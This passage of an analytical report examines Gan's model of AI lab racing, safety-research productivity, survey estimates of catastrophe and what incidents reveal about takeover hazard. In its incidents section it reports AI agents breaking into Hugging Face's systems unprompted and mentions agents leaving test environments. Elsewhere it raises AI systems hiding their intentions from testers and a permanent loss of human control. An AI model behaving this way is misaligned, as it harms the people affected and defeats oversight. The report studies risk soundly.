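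### Why nobody has measured safety productivity

No experiment has measured safety productivity, σ, and the effect is small enough that measuring it directly would be hard. At Gan's fitted value of 0.086, a month of research lowers later hazard by 8.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need to observe about 2,200 failures before the month's work and about 2,000 after it, under the same conditions. A year of research would lower the hazard by 64 percent, which they could detect with about 28 failures before and 10 after. Researchers could collect that many minor failures in tests, but they couldn't do this for catastrophes.

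Researchers could measure σ for minor failures and assume that it applies to catastrophes, but fixing known failures gives little evidence about unknown ones. If a team, or a group of AI systems doing alignment research, fixes ten known failures in a month, the hazard falls only by the part that those ten caused.

| Part of the hazard the ten failures caused | Safety knowledge gained | Equivalent research at the fitted rate |
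|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 0.69 | 8 months |
| 90% | 2.30 | 27 months |

The same perfect result could be worth one month of ordinary safety research or more than two years. The list also probably consists of failures that people can already recognise and score. It might therefore omit systems that hide their intentions from testers, though such systems could account for much of the danger. A fix that works on the tested model may also fail on its successor. A study like this can show that automated researchers solve well-defined problems quickly, but estimating σ from it also requires judging how much of the danger those problems represent.

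Errors in σ have large effects. Gan varies σ while holding fixed how dangerous AI would be without safety research, and lets labs choose new research shares in response.

| Safety productivity, relative to the fitted value | Catastrophe with research at 50% | Catastrophe after racing labs respond | Catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
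| 1.25 | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

Labs race harder when safety research works better, and this cancels more than a quarter of the benefit in the last three rows. They also race harder in the first row, because they would learn less from an extra month and so have less reason to wait. If safety research achieved nothing, even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

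The common rule looks safe at every productivity in the table because it allows years for knowledge to accumulate. This result depends on the assumptions, made in every row, that knowledge keeps its value and that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

### What surveys say about catastrophe

The full-speed probability of 75 percent is far above the probability most AI researchers give for catastrophe in general. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5 percent when the question was whether future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 percent when it specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording, or the difference between the groups who answered,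 doubled the median.

The answers also varied widely. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so the median of 5 percent does not represent a consensus.

Other estimates measure different things. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who in 2025 gave a 75 percent chance of a takeover if takeoff happens with almost no safety effort. These estimates are compatible, because someone can expect such a takeoff to end badly and still think that people will probably avoid one.

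None of these answers gives a monthly hazard without further assumptions. Take a person who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100.

- Spread evenly over about 74 years, that is a hazard of 0.00012 a month.
- If all the danger falls in one 18-month takeoff period that is certain to happen, the average is 0.0059 a month.
- If the takeoff has only an even chance of happening this century, the danger given that it happens is 20 percent, and the average rises to 0.012 a month.
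- If three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months, as in Gan's scenario, the hazard then averages 0.056 a month.

All of these hazards fit the same survey answer, but the highest is about 470 times the lowest. Subtracting the effect of safety research from such an answer could also count that research twice, as *Safety timelines* probably did.

A lower starting probability of catastrophe makes pacing less valuable but doesn't change how most policies rank in the model. In Gan's scenario, the best policy found among those that take safety compute only from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan finds that the same policy would cut a 10 percent chance to 5.3 percent and a 5 percent chance to 2.6 percent. Customers give up the same amount of service in every case, but the reduction from 5 percent is only a tenth as large, in percentage points, as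 the reduction from 75 percent.

### What incidents can tell us

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to, so estimates that put the chance of such behaviour near zero were wrong. It is much harder to estimate the hazard rate of catastrophe from the attack.

The missing number is how many incidents occur for each catastrophe. With three serious incidents a year, the hazard is 0.025 a month if one in ten would end in a permanent loss of control, but 0.000025 a month if only one in ten thousand would. Other industries can estimate this ratio from their accident records, but there has been no AI catastrophe to compare with the incidents. The ratio also probably changes as AI systems become more capable, since people might be unable to stop the successor to an agent they could stop in 2026. A rising incident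 count may only mean that developers monitor their systems better or disclose more.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the hazard. A year without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only hazards above 0.25 a month. The total hazard at the start of Gan's takeoff period is 0.0047 a month, and ruling that out with the same confidence would take about 53 years without a catastrophe, assuming the hazard stayed constant.

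Incident data are more useful for estimating the earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as how often agents leave their test environment and how long people take to notice. A model that broke the hazard into steps could use these data for some of them, but it would still need a judgment about the last step, where people permanently fail to regain control.

### Where the racing model stops fitting

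In Gan's racing model, the commercial prize has to reward speed strongly enough for labs to choose a 50 percent research share. Gan finds four cases in which no strength of reward does this:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- A 12-month pause at the start would leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent, instead of the 40 percent in the baseline.
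- State hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.

A shorter takeoff period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of waiting near dangerous systems adds more risk. At a 50 percent research share, the knowledge gained from a month's delay removes about 0.11 of cumulative hazard whether the takeoff period lasts nine months or 18. The added exposure is 0.064 in the nine-month case and 0.026 in the 18-month case. In the nine-month case, a lab whose rivals stayed at 50 percent would do better by either almost stopping or using every chip it could for capability research.

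A low probability of catastrophe causes a different problem. At 10 percent, labs have so little to fear that impatience and disregard for the danger each creates for others would be enough to push them past 50 percent. Competing for the prize would push them further.

These limits are close to the baseline. In published forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the median length of the takeoff period is between 9 and 18 months, and the calibration fails for some of these forecasts. The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are also below the limit, though they would be higher if they were conditional on a full-speed takeoff. If safety research accounted for only half of the benefit of the AI Futures Project's safety-case regime, a 12-month pause would leave a 61 percent chance of catastrophe, which is above the 49 percent limit.

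A failure to fit means that these inputs can't all be right together with a stable 50 percent research share, not that labs would stop racing. Gan therefore also runs cases that fix the strength of the reward for speed and let the research share change. The table includes some of these, along with cases that refit the reward to a 50 percent share.

| Changed input | Reward for speed | Research share when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule |
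|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | Held fixed | 95% | 77% | 9.8% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | Held fixed | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Prize is a quarter of the labs' total value instead of half | Held fixed | 8% | 49% | 5.8% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | Refitted | 50% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Three quarters of the hazard is state hazard | Refitted | 50% | 75% | 7.0% |

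The calibration can't determine the size of the prize, because a large prize that rewards speed weakly and a small prize that rewards it strongly would lead labs to choose the same research share. Evidence about either the size of the prize or how strongly it rewards speed would determine the other. One example is a record of how much business AI companies lose when a rival releases a better model a few months earlier. Unlike a catastrophe, this happens often enough to measure.
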